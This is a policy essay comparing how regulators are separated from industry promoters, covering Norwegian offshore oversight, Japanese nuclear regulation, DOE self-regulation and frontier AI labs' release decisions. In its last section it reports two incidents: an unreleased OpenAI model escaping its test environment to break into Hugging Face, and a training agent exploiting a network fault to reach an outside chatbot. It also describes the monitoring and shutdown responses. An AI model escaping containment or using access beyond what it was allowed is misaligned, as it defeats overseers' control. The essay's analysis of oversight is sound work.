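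The split came later and followed no single disaster. Norway's government was modernising public administration and wanted regulators with clear roles and more independence. It commissioned a review of more than 40 supervisory bodies, Statskonsult's *(Be)Grep om tilsyn* (2002). Offshore safety was also a concern. The government's white paper *Om helse, miljø og sikkerhet i petroleumsvirksomheten* cited the directorate's recent assessment that overall risk was rising. On January 1, 2004, the directorate's safety staff became the Petroleum Safety Authority. A later review of the new regulator, *Et helhetlig risikobasert tilsyn*, says an important aim was to reduce the potential for conflict between commercial interests and safety.

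In practice little changed. The directorate had already put safety and resource management in separate divisions, and the safety division already answered to the labour ministry, not the petroleum ministry. According to *Our history* by Havtil, as the safety regulator is now called, the new authority was essentially the old safety division. The clearest addition to its work was responsibility for safety at some onshore plants. The founding decree, the Norwegian government's *Resolusjon om opprettelse av Petroleumstilsynet*, explains that the government added these plants because companies were starting to run offshore equipment from the shore.

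Rogalandsforskning, a Norwegian research institute, studied the split and found that conflicts between goals could move instead of disappearing, for example into the relationship between the two new agencies or into their dealings with other authorities. This is not necessarily a failure, since outsiders can see a dispute between agencies more easily than one inside a directorate.

Norway's regulator still had difficulties when the petroleum ministry was not in charge of it. Worrying safety trends in 2015 and 2016 led the labour ministry to set up a working group with the industry and other parties, according to the Norwegian government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime*. Norway's Office of the Auditor General later investigated how the regulator followed up safety problems, using four cases that included the Goliat oil field and the Mongstad refinery.

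On May 11, 2023, Norway's government gave the petroleum and energy minister responsibility for the Petroleum Safety Authority. The ministry formally took over on July 1, as its letter to the regulator, *Tildelingsbrev til Petroleumstilsynet for 2023* (2023), confirms. Havtil's *Petroleum and energy minister takes charge of PSA* reports that Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said one ministry should be responsible for the whole sector, including its protection against attack. Security was a serious concern after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when Europe depended heavily on Norwegian gas. The government also proposed an extra 3.5 million kroner for the ministry's safety work. The authority's director, Anne Myhrvold, said that its powers remained unchanged.

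In 2024 the authority became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, and its parent became the Ministry of Energy. The ministry wants the oil and gas industry to last. Reuters (2026) reports that the government is preparing a white paper on production from the 2030s onwards, and that Støre says the industry should be "developed, not phased out". Norway therefore now has roughly the arrangement that the United States abandoned in July 2026, with separate agencies for resources and safety under one political superior.

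The blog Bud's Offshore Energy welcomed the change, arguing that fragmented oversight is bad for safety and resource management, and hoped that other countries would follow. A single minister can settle disputes faster, but the minister who hears Havtil's case for stopping production now also has to answer for lost production. Before 2023, the labour minister could make the safety case to a cabinet colleague.

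### Japan after Fukushima

Nuclear regulators, unlike offshore ones, are subject to an international rule on separation from promoters. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each member country to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not require the two to be under different ministers. Member countries review one another's reports but face no penalty for weak separation.

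Japan had joined the convention long before the Fukushima disaster. Yet its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Carrigan recounts that critics quickly blamed NISA's position inside the ministry.

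An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The regulators had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power but had not made the company prepare for it. These findings are evidence of regulatory capture as well as of a dual mandate. The regulators relied on the industry's expertise, and an agency outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power might have done the same.

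In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners, appointed by the prime minister with parliament's consent, make their own decisions. The founding law also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Even after an agency is moved, an official who expects to go back to the industry ministry has a reason not to upset it, and the rule addresses that problem.

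The new authority has been much stricter. Its 2013 safety standards applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. But Japan had just suffered a nuclear disaster, and even NISA would have had to tighten its rules. The authority gave better evidence of its independence in November 2024, when it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, the second at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. By then, more than thirteen years after the accident, the government wanted more reactors running.

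Japan has returned one important decision to its industry ministry. After Fukushima, it limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years, and put the limit in the law that the Nuclear Regulation Authority enforces. In 2023 parliament moved the limit to the electricity law, which the industry ministry administers. The ministry now decides on extensions, and it can leave out some of the years a reactor spent shut down when counting its years of operation, so reactors can run more than 60 years after they first started.

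Supporters say that how long the country uses a reactor is a question of energy policy, and that the authority can still close an unsafe one. It must approve each ageing reactor at least every ten years. The authority's commissioners approved the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did not make reactors safer. The supporters' distinction is reasonable in principle, but a fixed limit also spared the regulator from having to prove that a particular old reactor was dangerous, which it must now do in each case.

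### Separating the structure from everything else

The three countries changed very different things, and usually several at once.

| Change | Trigger | Who became responsible for safety | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1991 | Piper Alpha disaster | An agency under a different minister | Safety cases, new leadership, plans for more staff |
| Norway, 2004 | Public-sector reform and concern about risk | A separate agency under the same minister | Some onshore plants added |
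| Japan, 2012 | Fukushima disaster | An independent commission | Stricter standards, limits on staff returning to promotional ministries |
| Norway, 2023 | Security concerns and a wish for one responsible ministry | The same agency, under the petroleum minister | A little more money for the ministry |

The British and Japanese cases don't show what separation achieved by itself. In both countries, a disaster brought stronger rules and public support at the same time as the regulator was separated, as also happened in the United States after Macondo. Separation may have helped the new regulators use those advantages, but nobody can observe how Britain's Department of Energy or Japan's NISA would have done with the same rules and no separation.

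Norway comes closer to an experiment because it changed one thing at a time. In 2004 it separated the agencies but left the same minister responsible for safety. In 2023 it gave that responsibility to a different minister and kept the agencies separate. The 2023 change is the better test of whether it matters which minister oversees the regulator. Norway also has a consistent measure of offshore risk across both changes, because the regulator still uses a project on risk trends that began before the 2004 split.

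Even so, serious accidents are too rare for researchers to learn much from a few years of figures, so they could learn more from Havtil's decisions. They could count how often it ordered companies to stop work or correct a fault before and after July 2023, and how often it gave way when a company objected. They could then compare Havtil with Norwegian safety regulators in other industries, whose ministries did not change. If all of them became more lenient at the same time, the new minister would probably not be the reason. A change at Havtil alone would be stronger evidence that the minister mattered, and it would come from observing the same regulator before and after its minister also became responsible for production, which Carrigan could not do with his 144 agencies.

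## What happened where the builder went on judging its own safety?

The 1974 split took the licensing of commercial reactors away from the people who developed them, but it hardly changed the oversight of the government's own nuclear plants. ERDA, and from 1977 the Department of Energy (DOE), made material for nuclear weapons and ran research reactors, and under authority dating from 1946 they decided for themselves whether most of this work was safe enough. GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002) describes DOE as the only federal agency whose facilities were still essentially exempt from outside regulation of nuclear and worker safety.

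The exemption was broad. DOE had 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites, according to *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Jones, 1999). Private contractors ran the weapons plants under DOE's supervision. DOE depended on them for plutonium but was also supposed to make them stop work when it became dangerous.

### Contamination at the weapons plants

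In 1985 the operators of Hanford, a site in Washington State that produced plutonium, put more than 25 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste into an unlined disposal site. Fultz (1987) told the Senate in *Environmental Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Activities* that federal and state regulators would not have let a private company do this without a protective liner and proper monitoring. The Department of Energy had regulated all its own waste until 1984, when a federal court ruled that its hazardous waste came under the same law as everyone else's.

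At the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, DOE let equipment deteriorate in the 1970s because it was considering closing the plant, then raised production goals in the early 1980s. DOE's own documents show that Fernald's managers put production ahead of the environment. In four months of 1984, the plant released about 273 pounds of uranium into the air. Uranium also reached three wells outside the plant, including one that supplied drinking water. Fultz reported high levels of groundwater contamination at eight of the nine DOE sites that GAO had examined.

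In 1989 a National Research Council panel found contaminated soil or groundwater at more than 3,200 places within the 17 weapons facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. A-Arms Plants Badly Contaminated, Panel Says; Cleanup May Cost $100 Billion*. The panel did not assess how much the contamination had harmed people's health.

Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that shaped plutonium into weapon parts, also had safety problems inside its buildings. GAO's *Summary of Major Problems at DOE's Rocky Flats Plant* (1988) describes three safety reviews by DOE headquarters, which produced 230 recommendations and concerns, many of them repeating earlier ones. By October 1988 the contractor, Rockwell International, considered 67 of them settled, but DOE had signed off on none. Many employees who oversaw safety were also responsible for programme work, so the dual mandate extended to individual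 jobs.

On September 29, 1988, a DOE safety official and two plant employees walked through a contaminated area without respirators, apparently because waste drums and a tool box hid the warning sign. DOE's headquarters safety staff reviewed the building, and DOE ordered it to shut down eight days after the incident. DOE's internal safety staff could therefore stop production, at least after an embarrassing incident, but they had been much less successful at getting routine faults fixed.

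The contractors' pay helps explain why. As late as 1989, GAO found that DOE was paying some contractors large performance awards despite serious safety and environmental problems at their plants. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about a similar arrangement, in which a bonus rewards the output that is easy to measure. *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Rezendes 1990) reports that DOE later required safety, health and the environment to count for at least 51 per cent of contractors' evaluations. DOE officials admitted that production had come first.

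The record was better where failures were easy to see. Injuries appear in the statistics within days, whereas a waste pit may leak for decades before anyone notices. The National Academy of Sciences found that the production reactors had never had a major accident, and that their contractors lost at most a tenth as many workdays to injuries as American industry as a whole.

By March 1990 the weapons complex was "virtually shut-down", Rezendes told Congress, and GAO estimated that repairing and cleaning it up could cost up to $155 billion. Self-regulation was one of several causes. Many plants were about 40 years old, and DOE could not recruit enough qualified safety staff. Private companies had also polluted heavily, and the government's list of the worst toxic waste sites included more than 1,200. But hardly any outsider had the power to make DOE deal with these problems sooner.

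### A board that could recommend but not order

Members of Congress disagreed about how much power to give an outside overseer. Representative Ron Wyden wanted an independent agency to oversee the weapons plants. He said DOE "trusts its contractors to put safety first" while often paying them for production (Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*). The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the energy secretary to keep the final decision for national security reasons.

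In 1988 Congress gave the committee most of what it wanted by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board's five members can investigate DOE's defence facilities, demand documents, hold hearings and review new designs before construction. In Biber's terms, the Board is much closer to a lobbyist than to a regulator, since it cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who may reject them, and it must also inform the president if it finds a severe or imminent danger.

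The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) reported that in its first decade it had made 174 specific recommendations and that no energy secretary had rejected any. It said it had also pushed DOE to bring its safety standards closer to the NRC's and to set qualifications for staff in critical safety jobs, while spending less than $15 million a year.

These are real achievements, but a perfect acceptance rate is ambiguous. Board members who know the secretary can refuse have a reason to ask only for what the secretary will accept, and a secretary can accept a recommendation without carrying it out quickly. The Cold War was also ending during these years, and DOE was dismantling weapons and had stopped producing new designs, so safety competed less with production.

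### The 1995 committee and the trial inspections

In January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked a 25-member committee whether outsiders should regulate DOE's nuclear safety. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), led the committee. That December it recommended that outsiders regulate essentially every aspect of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Either the NRC or a strengthened Safety Board would regulate the facilities, and OSHA would protect most of the workers. The committee called the contamination and its cleanup costs "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed.

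Joseph DiNunno, who sat on both the committee and the Safety Board, refused to endorse the report. He agreed that in principle DOE no longer needed to regulate itself, except for some weapons work. But in *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he argued that most of the contamination dated from before 1980, and that environmental laws had since ended much of DOE's self-regulation. He also thought the committee had not shown that more regulation would be worth its cost. His point about dates is a good one, but the laws he credited were themselves outside regulation, so the improvement he described partly supports the committee's view.

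O'Leary accepted the committee's general advice, and in 1996 she backed a plan to put all DOE nuclear facilities under the NRC in about ten years. Her successor, Federico Peña, wanted a trial first. From late 1997 the NRC examined parts of three sites as if it were their regulator: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a spent-fuel storage basin at Savannah River in South Carolina. OSHA ran its own trial inspections at the first two.

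The NRC concluded that it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately and Savannah River after some changes. None of the three needed major rebuilding. DOE and the NRC had planned a joint report, but they disagreed so much about costs that the NRC wrote its own.

| Item | DOE's estimate | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the three sites to NRC regulation | $7–23 million | The NRC thought this far too high, since few changes were necessary |
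| Dismantling two old accelerators at Berkeley | $75 million | The laboratory already planned to do this and expected to pay about half as much; the NRC would probably not have required it sooner |
| New radiation alarms at Oak Ridge | About $4 million | The NRC would probably have waived the requirement |
| Yearly inspection-related costs at the three sites | $2–4 million | DOE could offset some of this by cutting its own oversight |

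The $75 million came from a 1992 report, although laboratory staff had given DOE newer figures. Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, nevertheless told Congress in February 1999 that DOE would not seek outside regulation. He said the trials had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them.

Richardson had a better argument about benefits than about costs. At the three sites, the NRC found no safety problem that needed prompt correction, so it had little to improve. OSHA found more problems, listing 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, though it would have expected similar results at a private site of that size. Facilities that already meet the rules are cheap to regulate and have less to gain from it, so the lack of urgent problems kept down both the cost and the benefit of outside regulation.

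The trials also left out the weapons sites, where contamination was worst, so they could not show whether the NRC would have found as little to correct at an old plutonium plant.

### The case for leaving DOE in charge

Supporters of self-regulation relied most on arguments about national security. The Safety Board warned in 1998 that opponents of nuclear weapons could use licensing hearings to delay work that the country's nuclear deterrent depended on. It cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana that had failed to get a license after several years of hearings.

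Britain and France both let outside regulators oversee parts of their nuclear weapons research, which partly answers the argument that secrecy justifies exempting DOE. British officials told GAO that outside regulation had improved safety and made employees freer to raise concerns. The 1995 committee concluded that DOE used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. In any case, secrecy is a poor reason to exempt DOE's ten civilian science laboratories, which Congress asked the department in 2001 to prepare for outside regulation.

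DOE also argued that its facilities were unique and that the NRC might be too rigid in applying rules written for commercial plants. But the NRC was already licensing, certifying or reviewing more than 20 DOE projects. At one of them, in Idaho, it had waived an earthquake requirement, which saved $7 million.

Cost was a more serious objection for the complex as a whole. Estimates of the regulator's expenses reached $150–200 million a year, and DOE's staff put the department's own costs at $3.9–7.4 billion over more than a decade. The science laboratories would have been far cheaper to regulate. The NRC estimated that it could regulate all ten for $4.5 million a year after a transition period, and OSHA estimated about $2.1 million. The contractors who ran the larger laboratories said they could cut or reassign up to 30 per cent of their safety staff, provided that DOE reduced its own oversight.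 If DOE kept all its overseers, taxpayers would pay for them as well as for the outside regulators.

The Safety Board's more fundamental objection was about who should have the last word. It pointed out that a fine on DOE would only move public money around, and that a regulator could overrule the president and Congress on national defence by refusing a licence. It complained that the NRC had "no stake in the success of the regulated enterprise", but Congress had broken up the AEC to create a regulator with no such stake. For weapons, though, the Board had a point, since elected leaders may reasonably accept a risk for the country's defence. A law could preserve that power by letting the president override the regulator publicly, with reasons, without leaving every routine safety decision to DOE.

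The Board was also defending its own existence, since O'Leary's plan would eventually have merged its staff into the NRC. By 2002, DOE called itself "neutral" on outside regulation, wanted another study, and had missed Congress's deadline for a plan to transfer the science laboratories.

### The Safety Board in 2026

The Board now has one member instead of five and therefore lacks the quorum it needs to issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign appeal that blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the empty seats. The law requires DOE to cooperate fully with the Board, but in a letter to Congress in the summer of 2026, the Board's chair complained that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases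 (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

A regulator with licensing power could refuse to approve a plant until its operator handed over the records, but the Board can only complain. New plants have to wait if a licensing commission has too many empty seats to act, whereas if an advisory board does, the work goes on without its advice. Meanwhile, Los Alamos is increasing its production of plutonium pits, the cores that trigger nuclear weapons, so safety again has to compete with production.

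DOE's internal checks are changing too. In August 2026 it revised its directives for the national laboratories to "streamline oversight" and strengthen their national security work (Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*). The changes might remove the duplicate checks that contractors have long complained about, or they might remove useful ones. In October GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs DOE's weapons programme, had cut back its oversight of the security of nuclear material because it had lost staff (Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

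### Private reactors under DOE's authority

DOE has also begun to judge the safety of reactors that private companies design and hope to sell. In August 2025 it selected 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). DOE authorises these test reactors itself, so they can start without an NRC licence. The Trump administration aimed for three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

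Four reactors had reached criticality by July 4, one more than the goal. The first was Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at DOE's Idaho National Laboratory (Department of Energy), and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in June (Department of Energy (2026)). Deployable Energy's Unity was third (Patel (2026), *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*), and Aalo Atomics started its reactor on July 4 (Patel (2026), *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). By August 6, Oklo had announced that its Groves reactor in Texas was also critical, bringing the total to at least five.

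At least three of these starts (Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo's reactor) were "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test shows whether engineers correctly predicted how the core behaves. It shows little about emergency cooling, the subject of the AEC's dispute in the early 1970s, because fuel that has hardly run gives off little heat after shutdown.

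DOE's position resembles the AEC's at the time of the Fermi permit. DOE chose the projects, worked to a political deadline, ruled on safety and then issued announcements celebrating each start. The deadline does not prove that DOE's reviewers skipped or rushed safety checks. Better evidence would be records of whether they delayed any project over a safety question as July 4 approached. A zero-power test is also much less dangerous than running a plant at full power, because little radioactive material builds up.

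### What the NRC can take from DOE

A company that wants to use one of these designs in a commercial plant still needs an NRC licence. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finished a rule that counts DOE's work towards that licence, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The rule also applies to reactors authorised by the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department.

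The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already required the designer of a new kind of reactor to demonstrate that its safety features work. Under the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, an applicant can now do so by citing information from the department's earlier authorisation. The applicant must explain how that information satisfies the NRC's own regulations and show that the plant will meet them despite any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the earlier review.

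Suppose DOE has authorised a 10-megawatt test reactor in a desert, and its developer applies to build a 50-megawatt version near a town. The developer could cite the DOE tests to show that its fuel retains radioactive material up to a certain temperature. It would still have to show that the larger core stays below that temperature in an accident, and that the plant is safe with many more people living nearby. The NRC must decide whether the old evidence meets NRC requirements, whether the developer has dealt with the differences between the two reactors and their sites, and whether to grant the licence.

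A mistake in DOE's original analysis could be hard for the NRC to correct, because Executive Order 14300 directs it to consider only the risks from a design's new use and not to revisit those DOE has already addressed. The rule gives a sceptical reviewer more room to question DOE's findings, since the applicant has to connect them to the NRC's requirements. But a reviewer who reopened a question DOE had settled would be going against the president's order, and the president has already fired an NRC commissioner.

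Reusing test results is reasonable because real reactors can supply evidence that calculations cannot, and repeating a sound test would waste money without making anyone safer. But DOE's conclusions about what a test proves deserve more caution than the measurements, because DOE wants the designs to succeed.

### A rough comparison with commercial reactors

The worst accident at a commercial reactor under the NRC, at Three Mile Island, released very little radioactivity, while DOE and its predecessors contaminated nearly every weapons site. But weapons plants would probably have produced more dangerous waste under any regulator, because they dissolved fuel to extract plutonium and then shaped the metal into parts, whereas a commercial reactor keeps its fuel in sealed metal tubes.

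The Mound plant in Ohio released large quantities of radioactive tritium between 1959 and 1969, but the AEC was also responsible for commercial reactors then, so damage from those years cannot show what difference the 1974 split made. DOE also did not keep records that would allow a direct comparison with commercial facilities. In 1988 it had not worked out which commercial safety standards applied to its own facilities, so it could not tell whether they were as safe, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety*.

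Hanford's waste disposal in 1985 is stronger evidence against self-regulation, because it happened after the split and regulators would have stopped a private company from doing the same. The trial inspections of the late 1990s are evidence for the other side, since the NRC found little wrong at the civilian facilities it visited. But by then DOE had spent a decade under tighter environmental laws and closer attention from Congress.

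Two uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Piketon in Ohio, may offer the fairest test of self-regulation against outside regulation. After DOE leased them to another operator, they moved from DOE's self-regulation to regulation by the NRC and OSHA but continued to do the same work. DOE's staff calculated that regulation then accounted for as much as 16 per cent of annual operating costs. Comparing leaks, radiation exposures and injuries before and after the change would help show whether that spending made the plants safer.

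## Who judges the danger of frontier AI models today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, listed nine companies, including these three, whose policies set capability thresholds. California, New York and the European Union have since required the largest developers to have such policies, but the companies still choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results.

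### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company handles a model from training to release. At first the model runs only on computers cut off from the internet. Employees then use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, before customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review before internal use matters as much as the one before release, because a model with access to source code can do damage before any customer sees it.

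At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, top executives can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It has the final say on releases, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), and its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. This gives OpenAI some separation between the people who sell models and the people who can stop a release. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the company after its 2025 reorganisation, so it also gains when the models sell.

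OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three levels of danger. In biology, a model reaches the second level if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI first runs tests with cutoff scores fixed in advance. Some tests can rule out that a model has reached a level, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as trials by experts, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a level because it could not rule this out.

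Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that fixed promise in early 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

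At Anthropic, the people who judge a model's danger answer to a board whose majority is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust has also been able since April 2026 to ask for an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That could become a serious check, but the reviewers advise the company and cannot stop a release.

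Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, councils inside DeepMind and Google review the company's response when a model comes close to one of these levels. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
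| Who runs the tests | Mostly staff, with outside testers for the strongest models | Mostly staff, with some outside testers | Mostly staff, with some outside testers |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed one | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Company managers and internal councils |
| Who can stop a release | Executives or the board's safety committee | Executives or the board | Google's managers |
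| To whom they answer | The OpenAI Foundation's board | A board mostly chosen by the trust | Google's parent company, Alphabet |

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic had to judge whether the model had crossed CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

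Anthropic explains its two thresholds in the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

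In one exercise, 16 participants used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult research task involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 used it on one involving rare earths. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen people in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare-earths group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

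Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed little from existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2.

This decision was probably right. A model that cannot distinguish good ideas from bad ones does not replace a rare expert, however much time it saves. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have led to a different one. Without such a score, a company can point to some remaining weakness in each new model and reach the same decision, even as the models improve. He also doubted that these methods would predict a sudden jump in ability.

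Anthropic had revised the threshold itself only months earlier. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. The changes may have made the thresholds clearer or stricter, but Anthropic both wrote them and had to meet them.

Outsiders saw little of the evidence on biology. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but only for its ability to do AI research. METR was unpaid and relied on an early version of the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but its results appear in the card's chapter on alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

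MCNAIR published an independent review of the CB-2 judgement on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, using public evidence. Its reviewers noted that Anthropic relied on labor-intensive tests, and that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May. Reviewers who work from public evidence can check a company's reasoning, but they have to trust its data.

METR's work had more effect on the judgement of another risk Anthropic watches for, which is AI doubling the pace of its own research for a sustained period. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's estimate is too close to 2 to settle the question, so the answer depends on how much doubt the judge is willing to accept.

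Anthropic had faced a similar choice in September. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. These objections are sensible, but OpenAI's cautious approach, which counts a model as over the threshold when nobody can rule it out, might have led to the opposite decision.

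### OpenAI's pauses and its critics

OpenAI paused some of its own work at least twice in 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, one of its unreleased models escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its next model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It published a report on the escape later that month, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own.

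A smaller escape followed on September 20. An AI agent in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. It now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞.

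OpenAI published a paper on September 28, during this pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback, before continuing it. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, like those Britain requires from offshore operators, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

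The pauses are evidence for letting AI firms judge their own models, because they delayed work in a competitive industry. But both followed escapes, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop because of a test result alone. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. No law required OpenAI to stop, and it did not need anyone's permission to start again.

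OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September is harder to interpret. On August 18, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might meet its highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical". OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework allowed the release if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI was tightening its security at the time. Still, a threshold is a weak constraint on a company that can rewrite it as a model approaches it.

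OpenAI had also reorganised its safety staff that summer. Its head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive would take charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). If so, the company gave one person a dual mandate. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

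Some of the sharpest criticism came from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September to draw attention to what Coxon considered irresponsible development. The next day Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI deserves some credit for appointing someone with that view to the committee that can stop its releases.

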